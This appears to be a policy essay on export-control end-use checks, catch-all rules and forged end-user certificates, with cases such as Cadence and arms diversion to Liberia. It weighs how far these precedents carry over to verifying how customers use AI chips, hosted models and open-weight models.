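# Export-control end-use checks as precedents for monitoring AI use

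## What end-use checks are and why they bear on AI

An end-use check is an official inquiry, usually with a visit, into a foreign buyer or something it has imported. Officials want to know whether the buyer is who it claimed to be and is using the goods as it promised. Governments make these checks because many exports have both harmless and dangerous uses, and a seller can't see how the goods are used once they cross a border. AI companies and the governments that regulate them have a similar worry about AI models, which customers can use for good or bad purposes from almost anywhere.

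### One shipment, from order to use

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio gets an order for a five-axis milling machine, a computer-controlled tool that cuts metal very precisely. The machine can cut impellers for water pumps, but it can also cut parts for missiles. The official term for an item with both civilian and military uses is "dual-use."

Most dual-use goods leave the United States without an export licence, which is government permission to send an item abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, the need for a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end use and end user. The manufacturer starts by checking the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled dual-use items. Its ten categories range from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, and machine tools fall under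 materials processing. If this machine is precise enough to be on the list and exporting it to Malaysia requires a licence, the manufacturer applies to BIS, which processed about 30,500 other applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

The manufacturer names the parties to the deal on the form, using roles that the Bureau of Industry and Security defines for applicants. The manufacturer is the exporter because it decides to send the machine and controls the shipment. The trading company in Kuala Lumpur that signed the contract is the purchaser. The freight agent at the port is an intermediate consignee because it takes the crates only to deliver them. The pump factory that receives the machine is the ultimate consignee. The factory is also the end user because its workers will run the machine, and the end use is cutting impellers.

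Exporters cannot always find out who will ultimately receive their goods. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee* (2023) describes a foreign distributor that, for competitive reasons, refuses to tell the American seller who its customers are. The seller shows due diligence by asking, but may not get an answer.

Before BIS decides on the licence, an official may visit the pump factory for a pre-license check, to see whether the factory exists and needs such a machine. After delivery, an official may visit for a post-shipment verification, to see whether the machine is where it should be and doing the declared work. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment.

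A few years later, the factory sells the machine. If the buyer is in another foreign country, the sale leads to a reexport. If the buyer is a workshop across town, the sale is an in-country transfer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Under that definition, the factory would also make a transfer if it kept the machine where it is but started using it to make missile parts under a new contract.

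Diversion occurs when an exported item goes to a user or place, or is used for a purpose, that the licensing government did not authorize. It can happen long after delivery, as with the missile parts, or before the item reaches the factory, for example if the trading company sends the machine straight on to a third country. Goods often pass through an intermediary country for ordinary commercial reasons, which makes this practice, called transshipment, a convenient cover for diversion. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains that BIS refuses licences for high-risk exports to Russia and Belarus, so its staff look instead for shipments to other countries that seem likely to end up there.

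### Which US agency checks what

BIS oversees the milling machine's export because the machine is a dual-use item. If the Ohio firm had been selling missiles, the State Department would have handled the licence and the checks. State monitors defence items that companies sell abroad under its licences through a programme called Blue Lantern. When the US government supplies the missiles to another government, the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) monitors them through a programme called Golden Sentry. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* describes the same division between commercial and government-to-government sales.

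Both programmes rest on a section that Congress added to the Arms Export Control Act in 1996. The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* requires monitoring designed to give "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients respect US conditions on the use, transfer and security of what they receive, and that the items serve the purposes for which the United States provided them.

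The programmes apply at different stages. Blue Lantern officials can check a buyer before State issues a licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after the shipment, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Golden Sentry, run by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), covers the period from the transfer of title to the item's disposal. DSCA's manual chapter *End Use Monitoring (EUM)* lists what a recipient government must promise: to use the items only for their intended purpose, to get written US consent before transferring them to anyone else, to guard them about as well as US forces would, and to let American officials observe.

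In February 2026, the White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* ordered State, Defense and Commerce to set up a joint group to coordinate their monitoring. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry*, the group seems meant mainly to reduce diversion, not to assess whether buyers use the weapons for abuses.

### Four questions, one of them much harder

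Whichever agency sends them, officials check who has the item, where it is, what the holder uses it for, and whether the holder has passed it on. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, similarly says that officials on BIS checks confirm that the end user and end use are legitimate, that the holder keeps to the licence conditions, and that any reexport or transfer follows the regulations.

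A visitor can look for direct evidence on three of these. They can see whether the pump factory exists, check its owner and company registration, and look for the machine by its serial number. If the machine is gone, or another firm's staff are running it, someone has probably passed it on. Sometimes a small detail is enough to suggest this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that one US official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles suggesting that the recipient had given them to an unauthorized unit.

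A visit provides only limited evidence of how an item is used. The officer in the pump factory can see what is on the milling machine that day, ask for job sheets and look at what the plant ships. But BIS staff notify the foreign company or its government before a visit, so the factory has had time to choose what he sees, and he can't see how the machine will be used after he leaves. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reports that a favorable rating from BIS means the end user is using the item in full compliance with the licence terms and US regulations. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a short visit during which nothing looked wrong.

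The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme verifies that recipients still have their equipment and protect it properly. Defense officials told GAO that they had not designed it to verify how recipients use the equipment. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that Guatemalan officials allegedly misused jeeps from the department on several occasions between August 2018 and October 2021. In one case, the department itself concluded that the jeeps had been used to intimidate US embassy staff. An inventory is a poor way to catch such misuse, because the Guatemalan government still had the jeeps.

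The department relies mainly on reports from outsiders to learn of this kind of misuse. GAO found that the department was tracking more than 150 possible violations of all kinds in early 2025, and that officials had learned of 12 of them from news outlets or social media. In 2022, GAO recommended that the department evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how items are used. The recommendation was still open as of December 2025, and Defense officials were working with State on a study.

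How hard it is to verify an item's use depends on the item. A visitor can be fairly confident that a turbine built into a power station will keep generating electricity, but a milling machine cuts whatever shape its operator programs. The more general a tool is, the less a visitor can learn about its use from seeing it in a building, and AI models are among the most general tools.

### The same question about AI

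An AI provider may want to verify that no customer is using its model to design weapons or break into computer networks. A government may want to verify that a foreign military it has barred is not using the model at all. The first is a question about end use and the second is about the end user, and officials have begun to treat them that way. In June 2026 the US government enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describe this enforcement as the first of its kind and a stretch of existing doctrine.

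Controls on AI hardware already depend on knowing where chips go, who uses them, and for what, which nobody can reliably determine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines the US restrictions of 2022 and 2023 on selling advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions assume that someone can verify end use and end users after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop barred parties from renting equivalent computing power over the internet, but they don't provide the means to do any of this.

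How much a supplier can find out about end use depends on what it has handed over, which differs greatly among chips, hosted models and open-weight models.

Like the milling machine, a chip is a physical export with a serial number, and an inspector can go and look for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of checking on exported chips, sorted by whether they verify location, user or use. It rates three of the location methods as highly effective: on-site inspections, sudden requests to send back a particular chip, and measurements of how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Of the two methods for verifying use, comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business rates low, and auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer rates medium. Export enforcement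 does not yet use such audits. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results, but they fit the pattern from arms exports, where it is easier to locate an item than to find out how it is used.

Unlike an exported machine, a hosted AI model stays on its provider's computers. Customers send it requests over a network and receive only its output. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can keep a usage log, a record of who used the service, when, and for what. An inspector in a pump factory had no comparable record of every cut the machine made. But the provider has no site to inspect. It knows its customer as an account, a payment method and a network address, and the customer may be reselling access to people it does not name, much like a distributor who does not disclose his clients.

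The provider also cannot tell for certain from the log how an answer is used. A request for a program that scans a network for weaknesses reads much the same whether it comes from the network's defender or an intruder, and the provider does not see what happens to the answer.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, which leaves the supplier with little visibility into its use. The supplier may be able to count downloads, but the model then runs on other people's computers and sends nothing back. The files have no serial numbers to distinguish copies, and a user who passes on a copy still has the original, so an inspector who found the model where it was supposed to be would not learn where else it was. If another company runs the model as a service for its own customers, that company can keep a log of their use, but the original developer cannot count on seeing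 it.

Some researchers would look for evidence in the hardware instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce receipts of their work, so that an operator could prove, among other things, that safeguards against military use of a model were in place while it ran. Such a receipt would be useful evidence, but it would not prove how the model was used, because a safeguard can be in place and still fail.

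How much AI providers and governments can borrow from export control therefore depends on two things. The first is how often inspectors found that someone had diverted the goods, and what that implies about the shipments nobody inspected. The second is which steps of the procedure, from the buyer's declaration to the inspection, still work when the supplier is selling a service and there are no physical goods to inspect.

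## Catch-all controls: when an exporter must ask about end use

Governments define the items on export-control lists by what they can do, such as how precisely a machine tool cuts. They set the thresholds high enough to avoid restricting ordinary trade, so a weapons programme can often use items just below them, or ordinary pumps and computers. Catch-all controls are meant to close this gap by making the need for a licence depend on who is buying an unlisted item and why.

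A catch-all control requires an exporter to get a licence for an item that normally needs none. It applies when the exporter knows, has reason to know, or is told in a government letter that the buyer wants the item for a forbidden end use, such as building a missile, or is a forbidden end user, such as certain countries' military intelligence agencies. An exporter that is never alerted has usually broken no rule, even if the item ends up in a missile plant.

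### Knowing, being told and suspecting

The US catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. For China and some other countries, they also cover supercomputers and the most advanced chips.

The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, which settled a 2025 case described below, quotes this definition. According to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the wording targets wilful blindness. The wording has been in the export rules since 1996 and in the US law against foreign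 bribery since 1988.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell exporters directly that they need a licence. It may send a company an "is informed" letter, which states that a particular customer or use poses an unacceptable risk and that exports to that customer or for that use need a licence. Or it may add the customer to the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. A listing gives every exporter the kind of notice that a letter gives one company. BIS added 142 names to the list in 2025.

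The European Union's catch-all control is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*. It covers unlisted items for three kinds of use: weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported illegally from an EU country. If a national authority tells the exporter that the items are or may be for one of these uses, the exporter needs an authorisation. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. Article 5 has a parallel rule for surveillance software.

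The two systems differ most in how they treat an exporter who only has suspicions. In the United States, suspicious circumstances create a duty to investigate, and an exporter who ships without resolving them risks a finding that it knew about the end use. Article 4 lets each EU country decide whether grounds for suspicion are enough to require an authorisation. Exporters in different EU countries can therefore have different legal duties even if they have the same doubts about the same buyer. The regulation defines 22 terms but not "aware", and Article 4 does not specify whether an exporter who deliberately avoided finding out counts as aware.

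### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS calls suspicious circumstances "red flags." Its *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives 28 examples currently in force. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer turning down installation and training that buyers normally want, a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance, and a freight company listed as the final destination.

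An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says, and repeat it in its own paperwork, unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the exporter has to inquire and then reassess all the information it has. It can ship if there is an innocent explanation. If it is still concerned, it must either drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait for a response.

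This could tempt a company to avoid seeing red flags, so BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind." For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from saying what a product is for. Doing so does not protect the company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case.

An exporter who sees nothing suspicious generally has no duty to check the end use. This is a weakness because the examples of warning signs are public, and a front company with a plausible line of business and a normal shipping route can avoid most of them.

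### An order for 400 AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) adds 11 red flags for chips used to train AI models. Suppose a server maker in Texas received an order in June 2025 from a company in Johor, Malaysia, for 50 servers with eight such chips each. The chips are on the control list, but at the time a shipment to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia did not need a licence. The Johor company plans to rent out the computing power over the internet.

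The seller looks into the company and notices four things:

- It has never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the US restrictions began.
- Its registered address is a virtual office.
- The data centre where it wants the servers installed has not confirmed that it has enough power and cooling.
- It has not confirmed that none of its own customers have their headquarters in China.

Each of these is a red flag on BIS's list, but some are more informative than others. Any company founded after October 2022 raises the first, including honest start-ups. The last is more serious because it concerns who will actually use the chips.

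The seller asks for a business licence and ownership records, which show that the company's owners are Malaysian. A parent company in China would have made an export licence necessary anyway. The virtual office is a mailing address for a staff of six who work at the data centre. The data centre attests in writing that it can run the servers and that the company is authorized to operate there. If each server draws ten kilowatts, the servers together need half a megawatt, plus cooling. BIS recommends that the seller confirm such attestations by visiting or sending an independent auditor, and that it look harder at any data centre able to run more than ten megawatts of these servers.

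The remaining question is who the Johor company's customers are. BIS suggests that a company renting out chips attest that it is not providing them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. If the Johor company signs and nothing else looks wrong, the seller can ship. If it refuses, that may be another red flag, and the seller should turn down the order or apply to BIS for a licence. If the seller ships anyway and the chips are later used to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, BIS could cite the unanswered question as evidence that the seller knew.

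The catch-all rule was narrower than the attestation. It required a licence only if the seller knew the resulting model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller who knew that the Johor company's main customer was a Chinese online retailer would not have needed a licence for that reason.

BIS has since relied less on what the seller knows about end use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, regardless of how those companies use it. It also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Malaysia and four other countries, so the Texas firm would now have to apply even if it suspected nothing.

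### What counted as knowledge at Cadence

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List because it had used American parts in supercomputers that officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center until September 2020. BIS found that the centre was NUDT under another name, and counted 56 illegal sales and loans worth about $45.3 million. The goods were under light controls or not on the control list, but they needed a licence because of who was getting them.

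BIS did not list the centre as an alias of NUDT until June 2022, so an earlier search for the customer's name would have found nothing. BIS relied instead on what Cadence's employees had seen and written.

The centre's address in the customer database was 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. When the centre's staff wanted to attend training abroad, the subsidiary addressed the invitations to NUDT's School of Computer and wrote that NUDT would pay. Three months after the listing, an employee emailed colleagues a warning to be careful what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive." Engineers supervised an installation at NUDT's north gate. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance executive suggested relying on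 the customer's payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

In January 2019 Cadence asked the centre for a letter confirming that no prohibited party was involved, but sales continued for another 20 months. Cadence's own engineers had been to the site and could have told it more than any letter from the customer.

The case also bears on the definition of knowledge, which the Export Law Blog has criticized for not specifying when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. BIS takes the view that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, some employees in China hid the truth from Cadence's compliance staff. The company still pleaded guilty. It owed BIS a penalty of $95.3 million, and the civil and criminal cases together cost it about $140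 million.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection and stopped the sales in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military end users led them to look more closely at customers. Cadence then agreed to move the centre's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer." BIS treated this as a further violation, since the regulations also forbid dealing in goods known to have been exported illegally.

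Knowledge isn't always necessary for a violation. Gaps in Cadence's systems let three other companies, including Huawei, keep downloading software after BIS had listed them, although Cadence withheld the keys needed to run most of it. BIS charged Cadence for these downloads without alleging that anyone knew about them.

### Companies owned by listed companies

BIS has traditionally applied the Entity List only to the parties and addresses named on it, which lets a listed company buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 it published a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks, gives the example of a firm owned 35 percent by one listed company and 15 percent by another. That firm is restricted, and so is any foreign company it half owns, even though the listed companies'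 combined indirect stake in the latter is only 25 percent.

The rule would also put more of the burden of uncertainty on exporters. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner would have to work out the percentage that owner holds. If it couldn't, it would have to get any licence that the owner's listing requires.

BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. For now, a listed owner is a red flag, and selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its parent is likely still illegal.

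The ownership rule probably would not have changed much at Cadence, because an exporter must calculate ownership once it knows that there is a listed owner, and Cadence's credit staff could find no public information about the centre.

### Relying on the party that profits

One objection to catch-all controls is that they rely on a company to look for reasons to turn down its own customers. Some of the Cadence employees who sold to the centre earned commissions. Two months after the lawyers halted sales, staff were discussing how to retrieve hardware on loan to the centre, and a vice president wrote, "Our first priority is to keep them happy."

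Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly to South Korea to avoid losing business after BIS listed a customer. The company's compliance staff then applied the wrong legal test and concluded that it needed no licence. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, one of the people responsible for asking about end use was arranging the diversion.

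Penalties may not outweigh these incentives. Applied Materials paid about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the legal maximum. At that rate, a company with a 40 percent profit margin would lose money on average only if BIS caught more than one illegal sale in five. Criminal charges and lost reputation are further deterrents, but a salesperson may have collected the commission and left years before anyone investigates.

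Defenders of the system can reply that when an export needs no licence, only the seller sees the order. The evidence against Cadence was in its emails, expense reports and service records. BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" letter about the centre in November 2021, 14 months after the company stopped selling to it.

This is a good reason to make sellers report what they see, but a weaker reason to let them judge it. Cadence's lawyers acted on the centre once they looked into it, but the people with sales to protect had ignored it for five years. The EU's rule is better in one respect, because an exporter who is aware of a forbidden use must leave the decision to an official, but it still depends on the exporter coming forward. An AI company that runs its own model would be in much the same position as Cadence. It would know more about its customers than any government does and have a financial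 reason not to act on what it knows.

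## End-user certificates and how they are forged

An end-user certificate is a signed declaration that licensing officers use to check who will use an export and why. It often includes a promise not to pass the goods on. Chemical exporters collect a similar document called an end-use declaration. Many governments won't license an arms export without a certificate, so traffickers forge certificates, buy them from officials, or find a government willing to sign a false one.

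### What the buyer signs

In February 1999 Lieutenant-Colonel Gilbert Diendéré, head of the Presidential Guard of Burkina Faso, signed an end-user certificate for a purchase of Ukrainian weapons. It authorized a company based in Gibraltar to buy them for the sole use of Burkina Faso's Ministry of Defence and certified that Burkina Faso was the final destination. Ukraine's state arms exporter received the certificate, and Ukraine licensed the sale. The parties and the signature were real, but United Nations experts investigating the arming of rebels in Sierra Leone found that most of the weapons had gone on to Liberia within days.

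Newer certificates contain more than this one did. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, publishes a model form, the *End User Certificate for Small Arms and Light Weapons*. The importer, the end user and any other parties give their names, sign, and state the contract number, the type, quantity and value of the goods, and what the goods are for. The end user promises that only it will use the goods, and only for the stated purpose. It can also agree to confirm delivery on request, and to let officials of the exporting state verify the end use "at any time on their demand." An official of the importing government then signs and stamps the form to certify that the facts in it are true.

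The end user must also choose one of four promises about re-export:

- It will not re-export the goods at all.
- It will re-export them only with the written approval of the exporting state.
- It will need that approval except for countries named on the form.
- It will re-export them only with the written approval of its own state.

The last promise is much weaker than the others. If Burkina Faso had bought its weapons on those terms, its government, which was secretly sending them to Liberia, could have approved the transfer itself.

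### How the main forms differ

The American equivalent is the DSP-83, or Nontransfer and Use Certificate. The U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* explains that companies must submit one to export classified items or "significant military equipment", meaning items with substantial military usefulness. The foreign recipient, the foreign end user and the American applicant all sign it. The end user promises not to resell or otherwise dispose of the goods, abroad or to anyone else in its own country, without the department's written approval. For agreements involving classified items, the foreign government must sign too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-transfer and use assurances* also allows the department to require a government signature when the end user is a private company.

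The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, has no end-user certificate form of its own. Its *End-User Assurances Commonly Used* (2022) is a non-binding list of essential and optional elements. The essential elements include the end user, the goods, their quantity or value, the end use, and a signature. All promises about re-export are optional. Separate Wassenaar guidance, *End user use controls for exports of military list equipment*, allows an exporting country to word its restriction negatively, as a ban on transfers without its consent, or positively, for example as "for national military use."

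The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/38* (2021) requires EU countries to obtain promises on both use and re-export before they license a sale of small arms, light weapons or their ammunition. EU countries may also ask the buyer to report loss or theft, show that it can store the weapons safely, or destroy the old weapons that the new ones replace.

| | DSP-83 | Wassenaar Arrangement list | OSCE form | Council of the European Union decision |
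|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Significant military equipment, classified items | Military and dual-use items | Small arms and light weapons | Small arms, light weapons and ammunition |
| Promise on re-export | Required | Optional | Required | Required |
| Confirmation of delivery | No clause | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Consent to inspection | No clause | Optional | Optional | Optional |
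| Importing government's signature | Required for classified agreements, otherwise at the State Department's discretion | Optional | Required | Depends on national practice |

Most of these forms commit the buyer to keeping the goods, but none requires the buyer to allow inspections. An exporting state that wants to inspect must add an inspection clause or negotiate access separately. Germany, for example, has a small-arms certificate in which public-sector buyers give German officials the right to check the weapons on site.

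Resellers are another weak point. The Wassenaar list and the EU decision both treat a company that resells goods on its local market as the end user. A certificate from a gun dealer can therefore be complete and truthful without identifying anyone who will use the guns. The EU does let its member states judge sales to dealers differently from sales to true end users.

### Checking that a certificate is real

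To authenticate a certificate, the exporting state must confirm that the signature is genuine and that the signer had the authority to make the promise. In the OSCE's *Standard Elements of End-User Certificates and Verification Procedures for SALW Exports* (2004), member states agreed on three ways to check this. A consulate can legalize the document by attesting that its signature and seal are genuine. An embassy can check with the ministry that supposedly issued the certificate. Or the licensing office can write directly to a contact point that the other government has named for such questions.

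Officials decide how often to take these steps. OSCE members verify certificates "as appropriate", and EU members do so "when deemed necessary", although an EU member must refuse the licence if it tries to authenticate a certificate and can't. Officials who check only the certificates that look doubtful will miss forgeries good enough to look genuine.

Governments also have reasons not to check certificates. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001), which examined arms sales from central and eastern Europe, found that false documents were easy to make and that authorities almost never checked them. A ministry that asked fewer questions was more likely to make the sale, and if the weapons reached the wrong country, it could say it had exported them legally. Nearly a decade later, Bromley and Griffiths's *End-User Certificates* found that national practices for issuing and verifying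 certificates were still not always adequate.

Cost doesn't justify failing to verify end-user certificates, at least for major weapons. The U.S. Department of State expects about 2,947 DSP-83 certificates a year, or roughly 12 per working day, and a small staff could ask the foreign ministry or company about each one. Confirming every dual-use sale would be harder, since BIS alone processes about ten times as many licence applications.

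### What can be false

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sorts the misuse of end-user documents into missing information, failure to authenticate, falsified documents, and broken assurances. The first two are lapses by the exporting state, and the last two are deceptions by someone else. Asking what exactly was false is a more useful way to find out which control would have stopped a diversion.

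- A trafficker may forge the entire document. The ministry named on it never issued it, so asking the ministry exposes the fraud.
- A corrupt official may sell a genuine form. According to Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008), a trafficker can buy a blank certificate, already signed and stamped, for as little as $200. Comparing the signature with a specimen won't help, because it is authentic. The exporter has to reach someone in the ministry other than the seller, and that person needs a record of what the ministry really issued.
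- A trafficker may alter a genuine certificate or use it twice, for example by adding a zero to the quantity or by showing the same paper to two exporting countries. A serial number, an expiry date and the ministry's own copy can reveal this.
- The certificate may be authentic in every respect while the signer is lying about the purpose, or later breaks his promise. Only evidence from outside the document can reveal that.

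On the DSP-83, the American applicant states that it made no corrections or additions after the foreign parties signed. This creates liability for tampering, but the applicant also has the best opportunity to tamper.

The sums involved make bribery attractive. The ammunition in one of the cases below was worth about $250,000, so a $200 certificate would have cost less than 0.1% of the deal's value.

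### Guinea's name on arms for Liberia

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Liberia in 1992. By the late 1990s Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, was supplying weapons to the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army in neighbouring Sierra Leone that was also under embargo. Sellers could not name Liberia or the Front as the end user on a certificate, so brokers gave them other names to use.

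Many of the false papers came from Pecos, a front company in Guinea. Human Rights Watch reports that Pecos supplied Victor Bout's arms-smuggling network with certificates forged in the name of Guinea's government, and that the forgeries led to embargo violations in several countries. In one case the network used a forged certificate from Namibia. Cole (2001) adds in *Procurement*, a short news item on the findings, that most of the fraudulent certificates named Guinea as the destination.

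The Slovak Spectator (2001) reported that UN investigators found the Slovak military had already sold small arms to Guinea in 1997, through a Slovak broker and on a forged certificate.

The UN Secretary-General had appointed the investigators, a panel of five experts, in March 2001. In six months they visited 37 countries and collected sales contracts, flight plans, cargo manifests, pilots' logbooks and bank records, which let them follow consignments from the seller to Liberia. Cole mentions that two shipments of attack helicopters, from Moldova and Kyrgyzstan, and a large shipment of ammunition from Uganda were blocked after the UN detected them.

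A licensing officer could probably have discovered the forgeries by writing to Guinea's defence ministry, as long as an honest official replied. Some frauds would have been even easier to detect. In July 2000, permission was requested for a plane with Liberian markings to land in Guinea with seven tons of cargo, described in its papers as aircraft spare parts. The supposed customer was a company in Conakry, but United Nations investigators could not find it in Guinea's register of companies.

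Traffickers could rely on authorities not to compare their papers. UN News (2002) describes a later scheme that used false certificates from Nigeria and a nonexistent Nigerian company. The cargo manifests and flight authorizations showed arms going to Nigeria. For the same aircraft, the smugglers filed flight requests to Liberia that listed the cargo as drilling equipment for a diamond mine. The exporting state and the destination's air authorities therefore saw different sets of papers, each consistent by itself.

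### Real certificates from Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire

The certificate Diendéré signed would have passed any of these checks. The 68 tons of weapons, which included anti-tank weapons and surface-to-air missiles, landed in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso's capital, on March 13, 1999. On March 16 a jet belonging to Leonid Minin, a business partner of Taylor's, took the first load to Liberia. Minin had offered the plane to Taylor as a presidential jet, and its luxury fittings left little room for cargo, so it made two more trips from the capital that month and three from Bobo Dioulasso, where trucks had taken some of the weapons. Witnesses told the United Nations experts that a second plane carried part of the cargo.

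The experts could reconstruct this because Ukraine had handed over its sale documents and there were records of the flights. Burkina Faso's government denied sending the weapons on. When the experts visited, officials showed them weapons that supposedly came from the Ukrainian shipment. This proves little unless visitors can match the serial numbers, and even then a few crates would not show what happened to the rest of the 68 tons.

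Confirmation of delivery would not have helped either, because the weapons did arrive in Burkina Faso. An honest customs officer could have signed for them three days before they began to leave.

There were warning signs outside the certificate. Burkina Faso's president was a close ally of Taylor's, and his government had acknowledged having more than 400 soldiers in Liberia during Taylor's earlier rebellion. RFE/RL (2001) reports that the experts accepted that Ukraine had received legitimate certificates but found that it had lacked restraint and diligence in its West African arms deals. That seems fair, because even though Ukraine could not have found a flaw in the signature, it could have asked why Burkina Faso wanted the weapons and who its allies were.

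Ukraine was more careful the next year but still failed to prevent diversion. In July 2000 it approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to Côte d'Ivoire. General Robert Gueï, then head of state, had signed the certificate, so Ukraine had no higher official there to ask. Ukraine says it authenticated the document and sent a representative to accompany the flight. Human Rights Watch reports that most of the cargo was transferred to another plane and taken to Liberia, in a scheme Gueï was part of.

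Italian police discovered the deal by accident when they arrested Minin in August 2000 and found papers in his hotel room showing that he had helped to broker it. He had bought about $1 million of weapons with certificates bearing Gueï's name, and the Ukrainian ammunition accounted for only a quarter of that. Human Rights Watch calls the certificates false and says that the country supplying the other weapons apparently approved the sale without checking them. Those weapons went into storage only because Minin's arrest had broken up the scheme. Minin had used one certificate that passed authentication and others that apparently nobody checked, and they worked equally well for him until his arrest.

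### Spark gaps for a hospital

Private buyers can lie about end use without involving any government. In 2003 Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman living in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps made by the American company PerkinElmer. Triggered spark gaps are fast, powerful electrical switches. Hospitals use them in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also set off the detonators in nuclear weapons. Karni bought through a dealer in New Jersey and said the devices were for a hospital in Soweto, South Africa, but his real customer was a businessman in Pakistan.

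An anonymous informant in South Africa told US officials about the plan. Federal agents let it continue, but had the manufacturer disable the first 66 spark gaps before shipping them. The devices went to Karni in Cape Town and then to Pakistan. Agents arrested Karni at Denver's airport on January 1, 2004. He pleaded guilty, and a judge later sentenced him to three years in prison.

As in the Burkina Faso case, Karni's signature was genuine but his stated purpose was false. Karni would have been much easier to catch, though. The hospital had no reason to protect him, so a telephone call to its purchasing department could have ended the deal. The quantity was also suspicious, because 200 spark gaps are far more than one hospital would normally need for its kidney-stone machines.

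When a middleman makes the declaration, the exporter can check it with the named end user. That check doesn't help if the end user itself is lying, so the exporter has to judge whether the order makes sense and then find out what happens to the goods.

### Promises broken after delivery

More recent investigations have started with the weapons themselves. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization, sends investigators to war zones to record the markings on captured weapons, then asks manufacturers and governments where they sent those weapons.

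Some diversions happen without anyone lying. *Tackling (Arms)Diversion*, from the Belgian peace research institute GRIP, describes the institute's 2015 finding that Islamic State fighters had machine guns and rockets that Bulgaria had legally sold to Iraq between 2005 and 2011. The group had captured most of them when it took Mosul in June 2014. Iraq had not broken a promise about re-export, and even the best authentication of certificates would not have protected its armouries. The relevant controls are the optional clauses on safe storage and reporting losses in the EU's list.

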